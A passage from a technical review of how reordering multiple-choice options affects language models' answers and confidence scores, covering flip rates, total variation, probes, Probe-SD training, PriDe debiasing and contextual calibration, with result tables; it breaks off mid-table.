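With four options and 98% accuracy, at most 8% of the questions can flip, and the position gap can't exceed 8 points. This limit explains only part of the strong link between accuracy and the flip rate, because the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where the limit has no effect.

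In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order, using 24,000 model calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's ordinary accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, the general difficulty of the questions obscured the bias. Above it, too few answers changed for the test to detect a pattern. Tamba concludes that when a leading model shows no bias on standard MMLU, the bias is not measurable there and the model may still be biased.

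The exact range depends on the number of questions. Tamba's 24,000 calls amount to about 50 questions per model and subject, whereas Li and colleagues used about 14,000 questions in each position. With 14,000 questions per position, even GPT-5.2's gap of 3.6 points is much larger than chance would produce.

Using more questions makes a small effect easier to detect, but it doesn't show how a model behaves when it is unsure. GPT-6.1 Sol's low flip rate was measured on MMLU, which is now easy for the strongest models, and the effect of order grows as questions get harder. A fairer test would use questions the model often gets wrong, because that is where the decision to abstain matters most.

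## How far the confidence moves when the order changes

The flip rate misses changes in confidence that leave the chosen answer the same, such as Canberra's fall from 0.64 to 0.50 in the Australian capitals example. Total variation (TV) captures them by measuring how far all the probabilities move together. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ in one order and $p'_i$ in another, then

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

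The sum compares each option with itself, whatever letter it has. Three invented cases show how little the flip rate and the movement of confidence need to have in common:

| Probabilities in two orders | TV | Chosen answer | Confidence in the chosen answer | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 0.64 → 0.50, Sydney 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.14 | same | 0.64 → 0.50 | answers, then abstains |
| X 0.51 → 0.49, Y 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 | changes | 0.51 → 0.51 | abstains both times |
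| X 0.90 → 0.10, Y 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.80 | changes | 0.90 → 0.90 | gives opposite answers |

In the last row, a researcher who recorded only the confidence in the chosen answer would find no effect of order at all.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested Laya and Jev, two models that return probabilities for listed options, on 30 examples per dataset, each in four new orders. It measured how far the probabilities moved, as total variation distance (TV), and how often the answer changed. Laya's average TV was 0.554 on one dataset and 0.450 on another, but its answer changed less often on the first (61.7% of comparisons) than on the second (76.7%). Jev was much steadier, with a TV of 0.062 to 0.168 and a changed answer in 5.8% to 20.0% of comparisons. Answers given with low confidence are somewhat more likely to change, according to *Maya a1* (2026) for Laya and *Consider, Then Choose*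 (2026) for the letter probabilities of open-weight models.

### Four ways to read confidence

Developers can get a confidence score for a multiple-choice question with lettered options in at least four ways. Each needs a different kind of access to the model, and option order affects each at a different point.

| Score | Access needed | Where option order enters |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | Next-token probabilities | Directly, through the model's preference for letters and places |
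| Frequency over repeated samples | Text only, several requests | Through every sample that uses the same order |
| Stated confidence | Text only, one request | Through the answer the model chooses and any reasoning before the number |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled examples | Through the activations, which depend on the whole prompt |

Repeating a question in the same order does not remove an order effect; it only estimates the same biased probability more precisely. The earlier model gave option X a probability of 0.78 in one order and 0.39 in the other. If it replies with a single letter at temperature 1.0, it will choose X about 78 times in 100 in the first order and 39 times in 100 in the second. At a temperature near zero, it will choose the most likely letter almost every time, so its repeated answers will agree nearly 100% of the time within each order, on X in the first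 and Y in the second.

Agreement between repeated answers was also a weak guide to accuracy for GPT-3.5-turbo in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). The model answered 100 Chinese questions on maternity and infant care five times each. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.32 with options and 0.42 with free answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) was worse with four options (0.426) than with free answers (0.304). But the right answer was always the last option, D, which GPT-3.5-turbo tended to avoid, so option order may explain part of that difference.

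Stated confidence is available from any chat interface. Whether it separates right from wrong answers better than token probabilities do depends partly on what text precedes the answer when those probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) varied only that text, keeping each written answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, across five open-weight models and four datasets. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. The probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

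The average token score also rose, from 0.149 to 0.732. The method with the higher AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, counting only clear statistical differences. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. These scores are probabilities of whole written answers, but the probability of an option letter depends on the preceding text in the same way. A test of option order should therefore keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

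A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether its answer is right. The usual version is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ and $b$ are fitted on answers marked right or wrong, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A probe avoids choosing a letter, but the activations come from a model that has already processed the options in a particular order.

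### When the first token is not the answer

The probability of a letter is a sensible confidence score only if the model is about to answer with a letter. Instruction-tuned models often begin with "Sure" or "The answer is", or refuse to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer the model then wrote. With Llama 2 7B, the two disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. On survey questions about public issues, disagreement reached 66.2% with a looser prompt, and refusals were an important cause.

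Showing the model the required format could make the first-token reading worse. When one prompt included a dummy question with the reply "Answer: C", the first-token reading gave C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread much more evenly.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested how consistent the two kinds of answer were when the order of the options changed. The table gives the entropy, in bits, of the answers across different orders. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives two answers equally often.

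| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy, letter → text | Entropy, letter | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2 → 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 → 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 → 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2 → 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Where written and first-token answers often disagreed, the written answers changed less when the options were reordered. Some of the order sensitivity in early studies of letter probabilities may therefore come from scoring the first token instead of the written answer. This does not explain all of the sensitivity, because Mistral's written answers changed as much as its first-token answers.

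Rescaling the letnter probabilities to add up to 1, which is the usual practice, hides how little probability the model gave to the letters in total. Suppose A to D have probabilities of 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and the other 0.95 goes to words such as "Sure". After rescaling, A has a confidence of 0.60, although the model had only a 3% chance of starting its reply with A. A developer can catch this by checking the letters' total probability before rescaling.

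Even a high total probability on the option letters can mislead, because "A" is also an English word. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", whose first token could be mistaken for a choice of option A. To avoid this, they start the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token.

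With this opening, the share of MMLU questions on which the most probable token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. Calibration on MMLU also improved, as adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE with bins that adjust to the data, fell from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama and from 0.187 to 0.167 for Phi-4. Adding an instruction to reply only with one of the options had mixed effects.

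These checks are impossible when a company hides the probabilities. Some interfaces return only text, and others return the provider's own confidence score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the score from Jev's provider separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.745 to 0.876 on three tests. The provider has not published how it computes the score, so developers cannot tell whether the score is corrected for order. When Jev had to choose the better of two responses, swapping their order changed its choice for 3.7% of pairs on one test and 11.1% on another.

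### The space before the letter

A developer with full access to the probabilities still has to pick the right token. Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and a different one for "D" with a space in front. The software reads the probability of the bare letter if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, or of the letter with its space if the prompt ends at the colon. Published studies and evaluation software use both conventions.

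*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them on 15 open-weight models. On MMLU, reading the space and letter as one token raised accuracy in every model and lowered ECE in 12 of them. These five models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy, bare letter → with space | ECE, bare letter → with space |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 → 58.0% | 0.074 → 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 → 63.9% | 0.026 → 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.9 → 83.2% | 0.011 → 0.007 |
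| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 57.4 → 57.8% | 0.203 → 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 82.3 → 82.6% | 0.039 → 0.049 |

Treating the answer letter and the space before it as one token was enough to move Qwen2.5-72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B. The effect could be much larger on other datasets, up to 11.7 accuracy points for Qwen2.5-72B. A plausible reason is that the letter with its space is the token that normally follows "Answer:". The gains are much less reliable for instruction-tuned models, which most applications use.

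The study also shuffled the options five times for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy varied by about one point across the original order and the five new ones, while the choice of token changed it by 1.5 to 2.5 points in each order. ECE was 0.025 to 0.033 with the bare letter and 0.004 to 0.006 with the space.

*Mind the Gap* shows that a careless choice of token can have a much larger effect than the average effect of shuffling the options, so a developer should settle that choice before measuring anything else. But the average understates the effect of reordering, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. Moving every right answer to the same position has a much larger effect, such as the 27-point gap Zheng and colleagues found in LLaMA-30B.

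### Letter probabilities after reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually improves accuracy, and it can reduce the effect of option order. But it weakens the letter probability as a measure of confidence. The software now reads the probability of letter $c$ given both the question $x$ and the particular reasoning $r$ that the model has just written. The chance that the model will end up with that letter is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

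$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning supports B in 60% of attempts and A in the other 40%, and the model always gives 0.99 to the letter its reasoning supports. The software then records 0.99 after every attempt, even though the overall chance of ending with B is only 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. If reordering the options makes the reasoning support A more often, the recorded probability will still be 0.99.

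Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the effect with seven models on MMLU. The average probability of the chosen letter rose in all seven when the model reasoned first, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE got worse in five of the seven models. The right-hand column below covers only questions on which the model chose the same answer with and without reasoning:

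| Model | ECE, direct → after reasoning | ECE where the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Accuracy on those questions is identical before and after, so the rise in ECE can only come from the change in confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, though only slightly for GPT-4o. For the two OpenAI models, higher accuracy more than offset this rise over the whole test.

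*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Qwen3-14B, a recent reasoning model, which reasoned about TriviaQA questions before writing an answer. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.636. The model's stated confidence was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.825. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B is under adversarial pressure, the most probable letter just after its reasoning can differ from the one it then writes.

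### Stated confidence and a probe in four orders

Stated confidence looks far steadier than letter probabilities. Xi and colleagues tested it on 1,502 MMLU questions from 40 subjects that rely mainly on knowledge. They gave Qwen3-14B each question in four rotations, so the right answer appeared once in each position, and sampled five replies per rotation at a temperature of 0.6. In each of the 20 replies per question, the model reasoned, chose an option and stated a confidence from 1 to 100. A probe scored the same replies from the activations just before the answer.

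Five samples are few enough for their average to move by chance, so the researchers tried to separate that noise from the effect of order. For question $q$, let $m_{q,j}$ be the average confidence over the five samples in order $j$. Let $w_q$ be the average variance among samples that share an order. An average of five samples varies by chance with a variance of $w_q/5$. The order-related spread over $Q$ questions is

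$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q} \sum_q \max\left(\text{Var}_j(m_{q,j}) - \frac{w_q}{5},\; 0\right)}$$

Suppose a question has average confidences of 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90 in the four orders. The variance of these averages is 0.0167. If $w_q$ is 0.02, chance accounts for 0.004 of that, leaving 0.0127. The square root of 0.0127 is 0.11, which is the spread due to order.

The formula leaves some noise in because it replaces negative differences with zero, so they can no longer cancel the positive differences that arise by chance. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed noise, the stated confidence would show a spread of about 0.01 even if order had no effect. The probe's score, which varied more between samples, would show about 0.02.

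| Qwen3-14B on MMLU | ECE | AUROC | Spread due to order | Spread between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| Probe | 0.030 | 0.857 | 0.051 | 0.084 |

By this measure, stated confidence was nearly three times as stable as the probe, because it was near 0.9 for almost every answer. A constant 0.9 would have no spread and, with 83.6% of the answers right, a slightly better ECE (0.064). But like the constant 0.8 in the earlier example, it would be useless for deciding when to abstain.

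The spread also ignores which option the number belongs to. If the model states 0.9 for B in one order and 0.9 for C in another, the formula records no change. Xi and colleagues exposed this by taking the model's most common answer in each order and sorting the questions into groups:

| | Same right answer in every order | Answer depends on order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
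| Accuracy | 98.7% | 42.0% | 4.4% |
| Stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Accuracy in the last column is slightly above zero because a few of the 20 samples differed from the most common answer.

When the model's answer depended on the option order, its stated confidence was 0.85, but it was right 42% of the time. The probe's confidence of 0.57 was much closer to that accuracy. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its stated confidence was 0.89, higher than for the answers that changed. The probe's confidence was also higher for these wrong answers than for the ones that changed (0.67 versus 0.57), though both scores were lower than the model's.

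A confidence score can stay stable when the options are reordered and still be badly wrong. Mistakes that a model repeats in every order are also most likely to pass an abstention threshold, because the model's confidence in them is high.

### Training the model to state the probe's value

A probe needs access to a model's activations every time it scores an answer, which a text-only interface does not allow. Xi and colleagues' method, Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), uses the probe only during training. It has five steps:

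1. The model answers each training question 20 times and states its confidence. For MMLU, every sample has its own random option order.
2. The probe scores each reply.
3. The software replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end of the reply and wherever the reasoning mentions a number. It changes nothing else.
4. A second language model checks that the wording fits the new number. A reply that calls its answer "definitely true" and then gives 35 fails the check.
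5. The researchers train the base version of the model, the one without instruction tuning, on the replies that pass.

In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York instead of Glasgow as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so Probe-SD changed the confidence to 66 in the training text but kept York as the answer. This teaches the model to report less confidence in a doubtful answer without correcting it.

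For open questions, the researchers trained on 10,000 replies to TriviaQA questions. The ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence then fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA. On three other sets of factual questions, it fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on average, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. When they trained on the original numbers instead, ECE on those three sets was still 0.522, so the gain came from the probe's scores, not the extra training.

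The researchers repeated the procedure with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They compared Probe-SD with EA-SD, which replaces the stated confidence with the share of the model's samples that were correct. To test on unfamiliar material, they used MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

| Qwen3-14B's stated confidence | MMLU: ECE / AUROC | MMLU: spread due to order | MMLU-Pro: ECE / AUROC | MMLU-Pro: spread due to order |
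|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.085 / 0.729 | 0.018 | 0.127 / 0.697 | 0.016 |
| EA-SD | 0.109 / 0.783 | 0.072 | 0.130 / 0.773 | 0.085 |
| Probe-SD | 0.023 / 0.854 | 0.036 | 0.058 / 0.843 | 0.043 |

Probe-SD doubled the spread due to order on MMLU but still produced a much better confidence score. Someone choosing by stability alone would have kept the original model. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three rows, about 84% on MMLU and 81% on MMLU-Pro, so the improvement is in the confidence. The smaller Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern in a single training run, with ECE falling from 0.117 to 0.027 and the spread rising from 0.011 to 0.025.

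Xi and colleagues conclude that Probe-SD's confidence depends on order half as much as EA-SD's. Part of that difference may be leftover noise, because EA-SD's confidence varied widely between samples in the same order (0.198, against 0.088 for Probe-SD). The same rough calculation gives EA-SD a spread of about 0.05 even if order has no effect. Either way, a user who sends one request gets a steadier number from Probe-SD.

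EA-SD's poor result is surprising because the share of correct samples estimated the model's success on each training question much more accurately than the probe's score did. The researchers suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on information already in the activations. Their experiments on factual questions fit that explanation but do not prove it.

Training passes on the probe's limits. The probe is much better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which answer to a question is right. On factual questions where Qwen3-14B's samples included both right and wrong answers, the probe's AUROC within a question was 0.650, about the same as counting how often each answer appeared (0.637). Its calibration also depends on the kind of question. A probe fitted on TriviaQA still ranked answers to competition maths problems well, with an AUROC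 of 0.864, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.398.

Probe-SD also left the stable mistakes mostly in place. When the trained model gave the same wrong answer in every order, it stated an average confidence of 0.69 and was right 6% of the time. The probe gave an average confidence of 0.71 on training questions that the model had never answered correctly, so the training examples taught the model to be fairly confident in those errors.

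## Averaging over orders and subtracting the letter preference

Probe-SD corrects the confidence score by retraining the model. Other corrections take less compute and adjust only the letter probabilities, leaving the model and the question format unchanged. They either combine the results from several option orders or estimate the model's letter preference and divide it out.

### Averaging over several orders

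To average, the software asks the same question once per order, finds each option's probability at whatever letter it has in that order, and takes the mean. For a set of orders $S$, the score of option $o$ is

$$\bar{p}(o) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} p_s(\text{letter of } o \text{ in order } s)$$

Covering every order of $n$ options takes $n!$ requests, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Cyclic permutation uses only the $n$ rotations, so ten options take ten requests.

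Across the rotations, each option appears exactly once at each letter and in each position. A fixed preference for A or for the first line therefore helps each option equally often. Khan and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-0.6B compressed to 4 bits. When asked what would be most useful at home in a power failure, the model answered A in all four rotations. Averaging over the rotations gave the correct option, "flashlights and extra batteries", a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up. The researchers chose this question because averaging corrects the answer, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often averaging works.

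Rotation doesn't remove effects that depend on which options are next to each other. With the order Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, Canberra comes directly after Sydney in three of the four rotations, but in only a quarter of all 24 orders. If Canberra gets a higher score when it comes directly after Sydney, the average over rotations keeps most of that advantage.

Khan and colleagues measured how much of the order effect remains after averaging. They averaged over the four rotations of the original list and, separately, over the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages gave different answers on 19% of the questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. Without averaging, single orders from the two sets gave different answers 42% and 28% of the time, respectively. In tests by Ok and colleagues, about one in ten questions that got the same answer in all four rotations got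 different answers across another balanced set of four orders.

Rotation also puts "None of the above" first in one of the orders, so that option needs wording that works in any position. Reordering doesn't help if the list contains two versions of the right answer or omits it, because every order contains the same options.

### How PriDe isolates the letter preference

Rotating the options in every question multiplies the number of requests by the number of options. Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) to rotate the options in only a small sample of questions. Without needing the right answers, it estimates the model's letter preference from that sample and then corrects the model's answers to the remaining questions with one request each.

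The method starts from the multiplication formula. Let $a_i$ be the model's preference for letter $i$ and $b_o$ its belief in option $o$. If order $s$ puts option $s(i)$ at letter $i$, the observed probability of that letter is

$$p_s(i) = \frac{a_i \, b_{s(i)}}{Z_s}$$

where $Z_s$ is the sum of the products for all the letters, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

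$$\log p_s(i) = \log a_i + \log b_{s(i)} - \log Z_s$$

Now average this over the $n$ rotations. Every option stands at letter $i$ exactly once, so the beliefs in all $n$ options appear in the average, whichever letter $i$ is:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_s \log p_s(i) = \log a_i + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n} \sum_o \log b_o - \frac{1}{n} \sum_s \log Z_s}_{\text{the same for every letter}}$$

The letters' averages therefore differ only because of $\log a_i$. A softmax removes the shared part and leaves the preference:

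$$a_i = \frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_k e^{m_k}}$$

PriDe calculates this for each sampled question and averages the results into one preference $\bar{a}_i$ for the model. For every other question, it divides each letter's probability by that preference and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat{b}_{s(i)} \propto \frac{p_s(i)}{\bar{a}_i}$$

In the earlier example, the model believed X with probability 0.6 and Y with 0.4, and preferred A to B by 0.7 to 0.3. PriDe sees only the letter probabilities in the two orders:

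| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X at A, Y at B | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Y at A, X at B | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| Geometric mean (the average of the logs, turned back into a probability) | 0.688 | 0.295 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row is the letter preference. In the first order, dividing the scores by it gives 0.778 / 0.7 = 1.11 for X and 0.222 / 0.3 = 0.74 for Y, so X's share is 1.11 / 1.85 = 0.60. The second order also gives 0.60.

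### Why plain averaging gives a different score

Averaging X's two probabilities, 0.78 and 0.39, gives 0.58 instead of 0.60. The letter preference multiplies the odds of X by 7/3 in one order and divides them by 7/3 in the other, so the two effects cancel in the odds but not in the probabilities, where X gains 0.18 in one order and loses 0.21 in the other.

The gap grows with the letter preference:

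| Preference for A and B | X in the two orders | Average | PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.78, 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.93, 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An averaged probability thus reflects both the model's belief in an option and its sensitivity to order. When order matters a lot, the average moves towards an even split. Averaging each option's log probabilities over the rotations and then rescaling would instead give 0.60 in every row.

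Khan and colleagues compared plain averaging, log averaging and a majority vote. The three were about equally accurate, but log averaging had the fewest answers that changed when the list was reversed. For the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, 27% of answers changed with log averaging, compared with 31% with plain averaging and 33% with voting.

A belief that has been recovered exactly can still be a poor confidence score. Answers with a recovered belief of 0.6 may be right only half the time, in which case the pull towards an even split would happen to improve the model's calibration.

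### Where PriDe's assumptions can fail

The derivation assumes that reordering the options doesn't change the model's belief in each one. But a model reads the options in sequence, so its belief in an option can rise or fall depending on which options came before it. These effects end up partly in the estimated letter preference and partly in the corrected score.

PriDe also assumes that a question's letter preference does not depend on which option is assigned to which letter. A model that favoured A only when A held a plausible answer would violate this assumption, and a single division could not correct for that preference.

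The riskiest step is using one average preference for all questions. Suppose the model prefers A by 0.7 to 0.3 on one question and B by 0.7 to 0.3 on another. The average is 0.5 for each letter, so PriDe divides by equal numbers and corrects neither question. Labruna and colleagues found this kind of variation in Phi-4, which favoured different answer positions in different tasks.

A model's letter preference can also change with the prompt or the model version. Adding solved examples to the prompt changed LLaMA-30B's preference, and compression changed Qwen3-0.6B's. An estimate of the preference is therefore valid only for the model version and prompt used to measure it.

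Even a correct estimate of the letter preference has little effect on a very confident score. If a letter has a probability of 0.99 in a two-option question, dividing by a preference of 0.7 to 0.3 lowers it only to 0.977. Instruction-tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one letter, so PriDe would seldom move their scores across an abstention threshold.

### PriDe's results on 20 models

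Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on the same 20 models, using MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. They took letter probabilities directly from the open-weight models and estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's from 100 sampled answers, because that model did not provide them.

The table gives average changes in percentage points, without solved examples in the prompt. PriDe used 5% of the questions to estimate the preference.

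| Method | Requests per question | ARC-Challenge: RStd / accuracy | CommonsenseQA: RStd / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations on every question | 4 or 5 | −8.6 / +5.7 | −11.2 / +7.9 |
| PriDe | 1.15 or 1.2 | −5.6 / +1.3 | −6.9 / +1.7 |

PriDe removed more than 60% as much unevenness as full rotation did, with little more computation than asking each question once. It improved accuracy much less than full rotation did.

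On MMLU, PriDe's gain in accuracy rose from 1.2 points when it used 5% of the questions for estimation to 2.6 with 40% and 4.1 with 80%. The increase seems to come from the estimation questions themselves, which PriDe answers by averaging over their rotations. Rotating every question gained 4.9 points, so rotating 40% of them should gain about 2.0 by itself. By this calculation, dividing by the preference raised accuracy on the remaining questions by about one point, however many questions PriDe used for estimation. A small sample was enough, which fits the finding that the estimated preferences were stable when the sample ranged from 2% to 20% of the questions, though 2% of MMLU is still about 280 questions.

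The researchers also estimated the letter preference on one of five domains (four groups of MMLU subjects, and ARC-Challenge) and used it to correct the others. This reduced the bias, though accuracy could fall slightly when the domains were very different, as with humanities and ARC-Challenge. They recommend estimating the preference again when the kind of question changes.

PriDe can make a model with little bias more biased. It raised Llama 2 70B's RStd from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC-Challenge. Rotating the options in every question gave 2.5 and 2.3, respectively.

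PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to one of the model's original top two choices. Averaging over rotations sometimes changed high-confidence answers too, and made the probabilities much flatter. Both methods corrected more errors than they introduced.

### Estimating the preference from an empty question

Dividing by an estimated preference predates PriDe. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) applied it to GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*, with words such as "Positive" and "Negative" as the possible answers. They gave the model two labelled film reviews, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. An unbiased model would have given the two answers equal probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

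Their method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input:

$$q_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{empty}}}$$

Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative".

The correction could raise accuracy substantially. Without solved examples, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. The gain also depended on the choice of empty input. On a sentiment test with an uncorrected accuracy of 66.5%, the input "the" gave 69.1% and "the man." gave 79.4%. For their main results, Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string.

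Zhao and colleagues compare contextual calibration to zeroing a weighing scale before use. They note that, despite its name, the method does not aim to make confidence match accuracy.

An empty input can also introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the two texts match, and the model favours "entailment", the label for a positive answer. Dividing by that probability would wrongly penalise "entailment" on real questions.

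Averaging each letter's probability over real questions estimates the letter preference without artificial inputs. However, if each question appears in only one order, the average also reflects where the right answers are. For example, if a system always lists the model's main answer as option A, the model will often choose A because its main answer is often right. Averaging over rotations of each question's options removes this effect.

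Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, use empty questions for a different purpose. They tell the model to pick one of several meaningless strings of letters, repeat this 1,000 times, and record the share $p_i$ of choices at each place. Then they put the right answer to each real question in place $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

SCOPE also replaces the letters with identical dashes and tends to put the wrong option most similar to the right answer far from it. If the model chooses the four places 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, SCOPE puts the right answer in those places 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model choosing only by place would then be right 19% of the time, less than the 25% from blind guessing, so SCOPE penalises a biased model instead of just removing its advantage.

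Placing the right answer requires knowing it. SCOPE is therefore a way to design tests and cannot correct the confidence in an open answer. Its results do show how steadier answers can be less trustworthy. Jeong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 CommonsenseQA questions five times each:

| Method | Right all five times | Wrong all five times | Right answers as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
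| No correction | 337 | 34 | 91% |
| PriDe | 368 | 32 | 92% |
| Majority vote over ten random orders | 389 | 33 | 92% |
| SCOPE | 398 | 59 | 87% |

SCOPE had the most questions answered correctly all five times, but also by far the most answered incorrectly all five times. Majority voting did nearly as well on right answers without adding repeated mistakes, though each vote took ten requests.

### Balanced letters can still mean changing answers

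A correction can reduce a model's overall preference for certain letters without making individual answers more stable. Ok and colleagues compared several corrections on ten benchmarks with at least three options per question, using up to 41 open-weight models. One method multiplies each option's probability in the presented order by its probability in the reversed order and chooses the option with the largest product.

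| Method | Position gap | Questions that stop / start flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 3.5 / 2.7% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Dividing by the average letter probability | 8.2 points | 2.6 / 1.3% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Multiplying by the reversed order | 8.2 points | 15.9 / 0.9% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
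| PriDe, then multiplying | 5.3 points | 16.7 / 1.0% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe nearly halved the position gap but barely changed the flip rate, because almost as many questions started flipping as stopped. If its assumptions held and its estimate of the letter preference were exact for each question, the corrected answer would be the same in every order, apart from ties. The remaining flips could come from errors in the estimate, preferences that differ between questions, or order effects that don't fit the formula, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

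PriDe's estimate captures a real letter preference. Dividing by it made the distribution of letters on flipping questions more even and raised accuracy by about 0.5 points. Dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters made the distribution less even and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Multiplying by the reversed order takes only two requests per question, but it doesn't remove all of the letter preference. Reversal moves the option at A to D and the option at B to C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels, but a preference for A and D over B and C does not. On average, about half the spread of the models' letter preferences remained. Applying PriDe first removed more of it, which is why the combination had the smallest position gap.

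When multiplying stopped the answer to a question from flipping, the model settled on a wrong option about 39% of the time. In nine of ten such cases, that option had already been the most common choice across the orders. For 38% of the questions with a newly stable wrong answer, the model had been wrong in every rotation but had switched between wrong options. A system could have used that switching as a reason to abstain, but combining the orders hides it unless the system also records the disagreement.

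Ok and colleagues used the products only to choose answers. As a confidence score, a product would count the model's belief twice. In the X and Y example, the rescaled product for X is 0.69 instead of 0.60. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling restores 0.60.

### What averaging does to the confidence score

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who compared the highest letter probability in a single order with the highest average over four rotations. They used 300 questions each from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each cell below gives the single-order figure and then the averaged one:

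| Model and precision | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC |
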